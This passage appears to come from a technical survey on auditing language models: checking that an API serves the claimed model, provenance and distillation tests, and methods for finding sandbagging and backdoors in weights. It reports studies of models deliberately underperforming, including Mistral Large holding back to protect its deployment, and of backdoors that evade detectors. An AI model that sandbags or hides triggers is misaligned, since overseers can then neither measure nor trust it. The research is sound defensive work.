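where the expected value and the standard deviation describe text that the claimed model itself would write. Suppose that at each of 30 positions the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. It would pick the less likely token about three times in 30. A reply that does so eight times has z = (8 − 3)/√(30 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 3.04.

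An audit then has three steps:

1. Find the temperature at which the scores of all the replies add up to nearly zero. This absorbs shifts that affect every reply.
2. Count the replies whose score is still above 3.
3. Compare the count with a threshold from local simulations of the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. The threshold is high enough that each configuration would cause a false alarm at most 5% of the time.

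The researchers tested this on 26 services that appeared to be honest, 17 offering Qwen3.8-27B and nine offering Gemma-4-31B. They then simulated cheating by mixing in real replies from other models. For Qwen, the main substitute was the previous release of the same model, and for Gemma it was a cheaper mixture-of-experts model from the same family:

| Claimed model and type of reply | Power, 10% substituted, 200 requests | Power, 10% substituted, 400 requests | Highest false-alarm rate of any honest service, 200 requests |
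|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, short replies | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.035 |
| Qwen, long replies | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.002 |
| Gemma, short replies | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.003 |
| Gemma, long replies | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.069 |

For short Qwen replies, the threshold was seven. About 20 of the 200 replies came from the older model, but in two thirds of audits no more than seven replies stood out. Models from other families were much easier to detect.

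When the older Qwen release came from the developer's own platform and wrote long replies under default settings, the test detected the substitution at most 7% of the time, even with a quarter of the replies substituted. It detected the same release from another provider 69% of the time with only 10% of the replies substituted, so the platform's settings probably hid the difference. On short replies from the platform, the test detected the substitution 42% of the time.

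With thresholds that allowed for the same range of honest settings, the equality test and the rank test had no power against 10% substitution in the main short-reply comparisons. The equality test had only two replies per prompt in those comparisons instead of its usual ten, but it also failed in a separate check with ten. The power figures for *API-TAIL* come from constructed mixtures in which the honest replies were generated locally, so a real provider that mixes models could be easier or harder to catch.

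*API-TAIL* also does not test for quantization, because its legitimate configurations include 8-bit and 4-bit weights. Services that used 4-bit formats passed the test on short replies. An auditor who considers a 4-bit copy a different model has to exclude 4-bit weights from the legitimate configurations, so the outcome of an audit partly depends on which copies the auditor counts as the same model.

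### Fingerprints from single words

*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) identifies models by their answers to requests such as "Name a random number between 1 and 100". Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each tends to give certain answers more often than others. In 30 tries, Qwen3-Max answered 42 every time, while Claude Sonnet 5 mostly answered 47. Bruckner sent ten such requests in four languages to 165 models, for a total of $34.

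Bruckner compares two models by averaging the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their answers. This symmetric variant of KL divergence ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The median was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between the same model at two providers, and 0.46 between different models.

At the threshold where the two error rates are equal, the method rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With about 120 requests instead of the full set, both rates rise to 10.6%. This is accurate enough for a first screening, but not for accusing a provider. If 50 of 1,000 services were fake, the full test would catch about 46 of them and also flag about 69 honest ones. The genuine comparisons used two halves of the same data, so errors would be more common with a reference from another provider.

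In ten of 34 cases, two providers' versions of one model were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Those pairs are unusually similar, so the result doesn't support Bruckner's description of the difference as larger than two distinct models typically have. The method also showed that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, answers almost exactly like an open Qwen3 model. That is a reason to investigate their relationship, but similar answers alone don't prove that the weights are the same.

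### Probabilities and trusted hardware

Some APIs return the probabilities of tokens as well as the text, which allows a much more sensitive comparison with a trusted copy. Cai and colleagues call this the strongest software method, although the probabilities still vary slightly between chips and programs. In March 2025, 7 of the 11 providers they surveyed returned at least some probabilities, but a provider can stop doing so at any time.

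Secure hardware offers stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that can issue a signed statement of which program and weights it has loaded. This works like a hash check on the provider's own machine. In Cai and colleagues' test, using one reduced the text generated per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and 15% with a single request. Customers still have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and providers have to agree to use it.

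### Tests of shared training history

When someone suspects that a model is a modified copy, both weight files may be available but no longer match. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) presents tests of whether two models were trained from separate random starting weights. The tests use the fact that the order of units in a hidden layer is arbitrary.

Suppose a layer has five units, which can be arranged in 5! = 120 orders. The units' starting weights are drawn at random from the same distribution, so every order is equally likely. If models A and B are unrelated, there is a 1 in 120 chance that A's units match B's better in their actual order than in any of the other 119. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, each unit is still close to its original, so the actual order matches far better than the rest.

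Real layers have too many possible orders to try them all, so the test compares the actual order with a random sample of reordered copies. If the actual order matches better than all 999 copies in a sample, the probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the training data, so two independent models don't look related just because they learned from the same web pages.

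A copier can defeat this test by shuffling the units, which makes their order random again. The researchers therefore developed a second test that matches units by their activations. Two units that respond the same way to the same text probably have a common origin, wherever they are in the layer. This test also works when the copier has changed the architecture, and it can identify which parts of two models are related. Unlike the first test, it doesn't give exact probabilities, but it reliably distinguished related models from unrelated ones in the experiments.

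From how the methods work, one would expect them to respond to common changes as follows:

| Change to the copy | Hash matches? | Order-based test finds the link? | Activation matching finds the link? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning | No | Usually | Usually |
| Deleting or rounding single weights | No | Usually | Usually |
| Deleting whole units | No | Only if the auditor can realign the layers | Usually |
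| Shuffling units | No | No | Yes |
| Distillation into new random weights | No | No | No |

A positive result shows that two models share an origin, but they may still behave differently. A fine-tuned copy with a backdoor is closely related to the original, and two models trained on different data are closely related to each other if they started from the same random weights.

### Evidence of distillation

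A distilled student that starts from new random weights has no shared origin for these tests to find, even if it imitates its teacher closely, so evidence of copying has to come from its outputs. Good models often agree, so investigators need to show that the student resembles the suspected teacher more than it resembles other models of similar ability.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) uses a more distinctive signal, the order of a model's training data. Language models tend to memorize recent training text better than older text. If the developer shuffled the data at random, the probabilities that an unrelated model assigns to the documents should not correlate with their order. A correlation between a suspect model's probabilities and the developer's secret order is therefore strong evidence that the suspect model is connected to the developer's.

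A related test checks whether a text came from the developer's model. This could help in a distillation case if investigators obtain the text that the student model learned from. Both tests are resource-intensive because they require either a large amount of text or training additional models. Outsiders can verify the results only if the developer reveals at least part of the training order.

Traces of a model's origin can also disappear from its outputs. By Bruckner's measure, a model that Nvidia built from Llama 3.3 was closer to Qwen models than to any Llama model, apparently because of heavy further training. So if output tests find no link to another model, that is weak evidence that the model is original.

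### When one model's evaluation can cover another

Developers of compressed models also need to know whether they can rely on the original model's safety evaluation. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, covers this in its chapter on the most capable models. A provider can skip the independent external evaluation that the code otherwise requires if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model, but it must still carry out its own evaluation.

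The reference model must normally have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, and the provider must know enough about it to make the comparison. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The provider does not foresee any materially different way in which it could cause serious harm.
2. It scores no higher than the reference model on relevant quick benchmarks, within a negligible margin.
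3. It has no known differences, for example in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards, that could foreseeably increase the risk.

A quantized or pruned model will often meet the second condition, because compression usually lowers capability scores or leaves them unchanged. But lower scores do not show that the safeguards still work. For example, if the developer used unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge, rounding the weights to 4 bits might restore it. The provider would detect this only by testing the compressed version on benchmarks that cover that knowledge.

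The third condition refers to known differences, so a provider that never tested the compressed model's safeguards might not know of any. To rely responsibly on the original model's evaluation, the provider would need to repeat at least the tests of refusals and removed knowledge on the exact version it releases. The first condition could matter for open models too, since compression may let many more people run a model on their own computers, without the provider's monitoring.

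## Searching weights for hidden behavior

A perfect copy of a model also has the model's hidden behaviors, so some auditors have to search for behavior that nobody has described to them. Backdoors and sandbagging get the most attention. A sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability in an evaluation, which could make a dangerous model look safe to release.

To study sandbagging, researchers often train "password-locked" models, which answer badly unless the prompt contains a password. Such a lock is a backdoor in reverse:

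| | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with the secret phrase |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored model | Normal behavior | Planted behavior |
| Password-locked model | Deliberately poor answers | Full ability |

What an auditor can learn by damaging a network's weights depends on when the hidden behavior is active. A password-locked model underperforms on the test questions, so its score rises if the damage breaks the lock. A backdoor is inactive on ordinary prompts, so damage could remove it completely without any visible change, unless the auditor already knows the trigger.

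Confirmed cases of hidden behavior in real models are rare, so nearly all the evidence about detection methods comes from model organisms, which are models that researchers train to have a known hidden behavior. Researchers can then check whether a method gives the right answer, but a behavior that arises by accident in ordinary training may be easier or harder to find than one trained in deliberately.

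### The fragility hypothesis

Tests that damage the weights rely on the assumption that a hidden behavior is more fragile than general ability, or confined to fewer weights. This is plausible partly because models learn general abilities from long training on varied text, while a short round of fine-tuning is usually enough to plant a hidden behavior.

Suppose a model could answer 90% of the questions on a test but deliberately spoils two thirds of its right answers, so it scores 30%. If noise on the weights breaks this habit before it destroys the ability, the score rises and then falls:

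| Noise | Score of an honest model | Share of right answers the sandbagging model spoils | Its score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 2/3 | 30% |
| Low | 80% | 1/4 | 60% |
| Medium | 60% | 0 | 60% |
| High | 25% | 0 | 25% |

If the model kept spoiling two thirds of its right answers at every noise level, its score would only fall, from 30% to 27%, 20% and 8%. The test therefore works only if noise disrupts the sandbagging before it disrupts the model's ability to answer correctly.

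### Noise as a test for sandbagging

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, were the first to try this. They added Gaussian noise to a model's weights, raised its standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and tested the model at each level. They repeated this five times with new noise, which gave about 500 noisy copies. Their measure is

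improvement ratio = best score of any noisy copy / score without noise

They used eight open models, the largest with about 120 billion weights, and three kinds of sandbagging. Some models had an instruction in the prompt to answer wrongly, and two had a password lock. Mistral Large, a model from the French company Mistral, had no instruction to do badly. It read a developer's note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. These are some of the results:

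| Model and test | Reason for sandbagging | Ratio, honest version | Ratio, sandbagging version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Instruction | 1.03 | 10.29 |
| Llama-3-8B, weapons-related knowledge | Instruction | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Instruction | 1.14 | 1.80 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, MMLU | Instruction | 1.03 | 1.56 |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GSM8K | Password lock | 1.00 | 5.00 |
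| Mistral-7B, weapons-related knowledge | Password lock | 1.01 | 3.12 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.08 | 1.52 |

The sandbagging version had the higher ratio in every comparison. A simple classifier using only the ratio was right 96% of the time on models left out of its training.

Noise can raise the ratio without restoring the hidden ability. Phi-3-medium's ratio of 10.29 means that it scored below 10% before the noise, since no score can exceed 100%. Random guessing on a four-option test scores about 25%, so noise that only turned the model's deliberate errors into random guesses would have raised its score at least 2.5-fold. The GSM8K results are better evidence, because its mathematics problems have no answer options to guess from.

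Most of the experiments also relied on an instruction in the prompt. Noise may simply have made those models worse at following instructions, and an auditor who controls the prompt could delete the instruction. The password-locked models are closer to the real problem, but there were only two.

The most striking result came from Mistral Large, which solved 20 of 30 problems without noise and wrote in its reasoning that a correct answer might put its deployment at risk. Two noisy copies solved all 30, and their reasoning did not mention the note. If each answer had an independent two-in-three chance of being right, about one copy in 200,000 would get a perfect score, so chance is an unlikely explanation even with 500 copies.

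Tice and colleagues assume that noise almost never improves an honest model by much. Later work on ordinary models makes this less certain. Gan and Isola reported that many noisy copies of large models outperform the originals. Gröger and colleagues kept the 20 best of 300 noisy copies and retested them on new GSM8K questions. In 12 of 18 models, at least one of the 20 beat the original. Any gain counted, however small, so luck may explain some of these cases. Dufour and colleagues got similar gains by adding noise only to the logits, so a higher score after noise need not come from anything hidden in the weights.

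### A blind test with honest models

In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners ran a more demanding test, which Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, describe. One team made five models, two of them sandbagging. Another team had to find out which, first without training the models and then with permission to train them. The table gives the investigators' confidence that each model was sandbagging:

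| Model | What it really was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | A 70-billion-weight model that imitates an 8-billion-weight one unless it sees a password | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | A model that holds back only on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, with a habit of using double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, but sometimes switches languages | 91% | 49% |
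| Yew | An honest 8-billion-weight model with 300 extra layers that do nothing | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. The game's scoring rules rewarded extreme answers, so the figures probably exaggerate their confidence. Yew has 73 billion weights, but its extra layers pass their input on unchanged, so it computes the same function as the small Llama model inside it. The investigators had that small model for comparison, but they expected better answers from a model of Yew's size and mistook Yew's weak answers for deliberate failure.

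The researchers tried the noise test only after the game, when they knew the answers. They used low-rank noise and first confirmed that it worked on models instructed to do badly, where the ratio was typically about 2. On Cedar and Oak, the average ratio was 1.094 for tasks on which the models were sandbagging and 1.038 for tasks on which they performed well. The difference was statistically significant but small. Noise often raised Cedar's score even when the prompt contained the password and the model was not sandbagging.

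The ratio depended more on how far a model's performance had fallen below that of the Llama model it came from. The correlation was 0.74, and it looked much the same with the password as without it. On a set of reasoning problems, for example, Oak scored 80% and the original Llama model 88%. Nobody had trained Oak to hold back on these problems, so the loss was probably a side effect of its other training, but noise raised Oak's score here too.

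### Why higher scores cause false alarms

A rise in the score shows at most that a model can do better than it did. The earlier score may have been low because of sandbagging, poor fine-tuning or an unfamiliar answer format. The noise test cannot distinguish these causes, so an auditor who treats every rise as sandbagging will misclassify models that underperformed for other reasons.

Picking the best of many noisy copies also inflates the ratio. If a model that is not sandbagging answers 120 of 200 questions correctly and noise changes 20 of its answers at random, the best of 50 copies would gain about ten correct answers by luck. The ratio would then be 130/120, or 1.08, which is nearly as high as the average for Cedar and Oak when they were sandbagging.

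If the ratios follow bell curves with the published averages and standard deviations (0.116 for sandbagging and 0.076 otherwise), a cutoff of 1.15 would flag about 31% of sandbagging cases and 7% of honest ones. If 50 of 1,000 evaluations involved sandbagging, the test would find about 16 of them and raise about 67 false alarms.

Training the models was more effective than adding noise. The researchers fine-tuned each model on one correct solution to one test question and kept the saved copy with the highest score:

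| Model and task | Before | With the password | After training on one solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar, reasoning problems | 75% | 90% | 92% |
| Oak, hacking exercises | 28% | 41% | 64% |
| Baobab (honest), graduate-level science | 55% | – | 65% |
| Yew (honest), graduate-level science | 26% | – | 35% |

Training follows the gradient toward better answers, while random noise can disrupt sandbagging only by chance. But training also improved the honest models, so it is better for measuring what a model can do than for proving that the model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend using training to remove any sandbagging, whether or not anyone has detected it. For estimating how dangerous a model could be, an accidental loss of performance matters as much as a deliberate one, because either makes the reported score too low.

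### Where a hidden behavior is located

The fragility hypothesis would be more convincing if hidden behaviors occupied a small, separate part of a network. Some do, depending on how they were introduced. Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, created 48 sandbagging models from three originals, using instructions, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or a method called circuit breaking.

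For each layer, they computed the model's average activations when it was sandbagging and when it was answering honestly. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Then, while the model was sandbagging, they reset the activations along that direction to their honest value at a single layer.

This edit restored the ability in 28 of 33 models with the first three kinds of sandbagging. The median model recovered 96% of its hidden accuracy. The edit has to be made at the right depth. If it's too early, later layers push the activations back toward sandbagging, and if it's too late, the network has already computed its answer.

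The single-layer edit failed at every layer with circuit breaking, a training method that pushes activations away from their normal values across a band of layers, so no single direction at one layer controls the behavior. Tan and colleagues still restored the ability by taking the activations that the password normally produces and inserting them into every layer's attention. Both edits require examples of the model answering honestly, so these experiments show where sandbagging happens in a known case but don't provide a way to discover it.

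A backdoor can share components with a model's ordinary abilities. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had planted a harmless language-switching trigger during the original training. The paper listed the ten attention heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in choosing the output language. Three to six heads appeared on both lists, depending on the model. Deleting the trigger's heads would therefore probably also damage ordinary language ability.

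*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the signal through the 8-billion-weight version. Attention heads in the first 10–20% of the layers combine the trigger's nine tokens. The signal then travels through the middle layers in a direction separate from the one that normally represents language. Detectors that identify the language from activations still classified the text as English, although the model was about to write French. A detector built for an ordinary ability can therefore miss a backdoor that shares components with that ability.

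### Pruning backdoored models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested the hypothesis for backdoors on a much larger scale. They made about 800 backdoored models from six originals with 1 to 70 billion weights. The trigger makes each model do one of four things: comply with harmful requests, label dangerous messages as safe, write negatively about everything, or write negatively about one person.

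They expected pruning to remove the backdoors before it removed general ability, which they measured with MMLU. Attack success is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behavior appears. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the last column counts only the part of the score above that level:

| Backdoor, and the half they removed | Attack success | MMLU | Attack success kept | MMLU above guessing kept |
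|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance, attention heads | 21% → 10% | 58% → 44% | 48% | 58% |
| Compliance, feed-forward blocks | 21% → 7% | 58% → 44% | 33% | 58% |
| Compliance, individual weights | 21% → 2% | 58% → 30% | 10% | 15% |
| Negative tone, heads or blocks | 46% → 26% | 58% → 44% | 57% | 58% |

Hughes and colleagues conclude that the hypothesis holds for compliance with harmful requests and fails for negative tone. The result for negative tone is clear because the backdoor and general ability declined together. The evidence for compliance is weaker than it looks from the raw scores. Hughes and colleagues point out that the pruned models kept about 75% of their MMLU score, but guessing alone would give much of that. Only removing feed-forward blocks reduced compliance far more than general ability. Even then, a damaged model may have failed to comply because it could no longer write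 a useful answer.

Removing 90% of the weights lowered MMLU scores to the level of guessing but raised the success rate of the negative-tone backdoor to 61–81%. This rise is hard to interpret because a language model judged the tone, and the pruned models may have been writing text too garbled to judge.

The experimenters could measure these effects only because they knew the triggers. Pruning might help a developer weaken a backdoor, but these results do not show that it can help find one.

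### Searching for the trigger

Hughes and colleagues compared two ways to search for triggers when an auditor has the weights and knows which behavior to worry about, but has no clean version of the model. The simpler one inserts each of about 24,000 tokens into about 150 prompts and ranks the tokens by how often the unwanted behavior appears. The other uses gradients to construct a string that produces the behavior.

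The simple ranking put the planted trigger first in 14 of 28 tests and among the top three in 17. None of the three gradient methods recovered it. They found strings that overcame the model's safety training in other ways, because their objective doesn't favor the planted trigger over any other string that works.

The researchers had added the trigger to the list of candidates to be ranked, an advantage a real auditor would lack. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million model runs, while testing every ordered pair would take about 86 billion.

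Ranking first isn't always meaningful either. In one Qwen model, 97% of random tokens also changed the answer from "unsafe" to "safe". In another test, 344 other candidates did better than the real trigger. Candidates must therefore be compared with random tokens, just as the noise test needs honest models for comparison.

Hughes and colleagues used curvature to separate triggers from other strings that work. They start with a number B that measures how strongly the model's refusal mechanism responds to an input x, and calculate

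M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

where θ stands for the weights in the last few layers. This matrix describes how a small change in the input alters the sensitivity of the refusal mechanism to the weights. The researchers take its largest singular value with the candidate token in the prompt and divide it by the value without the token. A low ratio suggests that the token makes the model bypass its normal refusal mechanism. Keeping only tokens with a ratio of at most 0.80 removed most of the false candidates and nearly none of the real triggers. However, the description of the method gives the cutoff as 0.70, so a test with a cutoff fixed in advance would be more convincing.

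Finding the exact trigger may also be too strict a goal. One model had learned a backdoor triggered by names for Joe Biden, but "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered it, in up to 97% of prompts. An auditor who finds any of these names has, for practical purposes, found the backdoor.

A scanner from Microsoft needs no prior knowledge of the hidden behavior. It tries to make a model recite examples memorized while learning the backdoor, then looks for phrases that recur in them. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed planted response and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21% at 95% confidence.

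### Comparing a model with its base

If an auditor has the model from which the suspect model was fine-tuned, subtracting the original weights from the suspect model's weights shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. *Watch the Weights* (2025) finds the strongest directions in this difference and flags prompts whose activations point unusually far along them. The method detected every triggered prompt in five backdoored models. Without subtracting the original weights, it detected every triggered prompt in two of those models, 41% in a third, and about 6–7% in the other two. This version also flagged about 10% of harmless prompts, so it did no better than chance on the last two models.

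This method waits for a triggered prompt to arrive. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, reads part of the trigger directly from the weights without running the suspect model. The method scores every token by how strongly the fine-tuning changed the early layers' response to it. The raw scores are nearly useless, because fine-tuning strengthens the response to some tokens whatever the task. In two unrelated, harmless fine-tunes of the same model, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from several harmless fine-tunes:

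| Token | Suspect's score | Average in harmless fine-tunes | Standard deviation | Standard deviations above average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 10.0 | 9.8 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Part of the trigger | 4.0 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 6.7 |

In this made-up example, the common word has the higher raw score, but only the trigger's score is unusual. In tests on two small models, the top candidate was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. Some of the models had also learned a harmless phrase similar to the trigger, and Khilar did not count finding that phrase as a success.

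The backdoor can work without the weights that reveal its trigger, so evidence that identifies a behavior may not help remove it. When Khilar reset every weight that the method reads to its original value, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In one 32-layer model, no group of four neighboring layers was necessary for the backdoor, although the first eight layers together were. The unit with two weights that can each replace the other has the same kind of redundancy.

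An attacker who knows about the method can defeat it without weakening the backdoor, and the tests covered only small models and an artificial task.

In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) compared differences in weights, activations and outputs on the same backdoored models, all based on Qwen3.5-4B. They turned each difference into a ranked list of words, hoping that a backdoor about whales, for example, would put "whale" near the top. A direction in a middle layer has no fixed meaning in words, because later layers transform it. The best method therefore multiplies the direction by an averaged Jacobian, which estimates how those layers would transform it by the time it reaches the output.

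With this correction, the weight difference ranked a word describing the planted behavior in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings. Comparing the two models' outputs on ordinary text worked equally well for standard backdoors, but failed when the backdoor left almost no trace in such text. Other changes made the weight comparison fail, and no single method worked in every case. The scores measure only whether the right word was on the list, and a real auditor would still have to recognize it.

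For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method designed to find the trigger ranked it just as high in these harmless controls. The method had detected that the model learned to recognize an unusual phrase, which also happens in harmless fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on text that contains a company's internal product name could produce the same result. An auditor therefore has to insert the suspected trigger into prompts and see whether the behavior changes.

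### Finding an unknown inherited trait

Weight differences can also help identify an unknown trait that a model inherited through subliminal learning. *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation* (Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for this. The teacher generates data for several tasks, and researchers fine-tune a separate copy of the same base model on each task's data, then compare the weight changes. The trait should appear in every change to about the same extent, while the skills for each task should vary.

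Suppose there are four tasks, and each change has one component for the trait and one for a skill:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Mean | Variance | Mean / variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trait | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| Skill | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

The average change points mostly toward the skill, by four to one. Dividing each mean by its variance reverses this and gives a direction that is almost entirely the trait. With many weights, the same calculation is

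estimated trait direction ∝ S⁻¹ × average change

where S is the covariance matrix of the changes across tasks. The auditor doesn't need to know the separate components in advance. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate is accurate if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and does not help with the tasks.

The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with teacher models that had a favorite animal and ten tasks, such as continuing lists of numbers or summarizing news. The trait direction for each task was computed from the other nine. Removing that direction from the weight change suppressed the preference with little loss of performance on the task. Strengthening it made the model mention the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as one about the capital of France. This effect is more useful to an auditor, who can identify the trait from the answers without having to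 guess it first.

The calculation returns a direction even if there is no hidden trait, so its output is a lead to investigate. The teachers also had the same instruction to love an animal in every task, so the trait was as consistent as the method requires. Egan and colleagues did not test backdoors, which may leave little trace in data generated without the trigger.

### Testing the deployed version

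No search of the weights can rule out every hidden behavior. Some models misbehave only after compression, as Dardini, Stanzione and colleagues (2026) confirm in *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models*. Some planted backdoors are provably undetectable under cryptographic assumptions, although *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that this does not apply to backdoors learned from poisoned training data.

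Auditors have to test the version of a model that people will use, with the same precision, software and standard instructions. Dardini and colleagues reach the same conclusion for quantized models.

Rounding also makes comparison with the base model harder, because the difference between the two files includes the rounding errors. Suppose fine-tuning makes a rank-1 change of about u to every weight in a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The change's singular value, which measures its strength along its main direction, is 4,096u. Independent rounding errors of typical size σ mostly cancel, so their largest singular value is only about 128σ. The change therefore stands out if u is larger than about σ/32. In the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B, where σ is about 0.00024, a rank-1 change of 0.00001 per weight would be visible, but one of 0.000001, the size of a typical unlearning update, would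 not. An auditor who needs to find changes that small has to compare the files from before rounding, and then test the rounded model's behavior separately.
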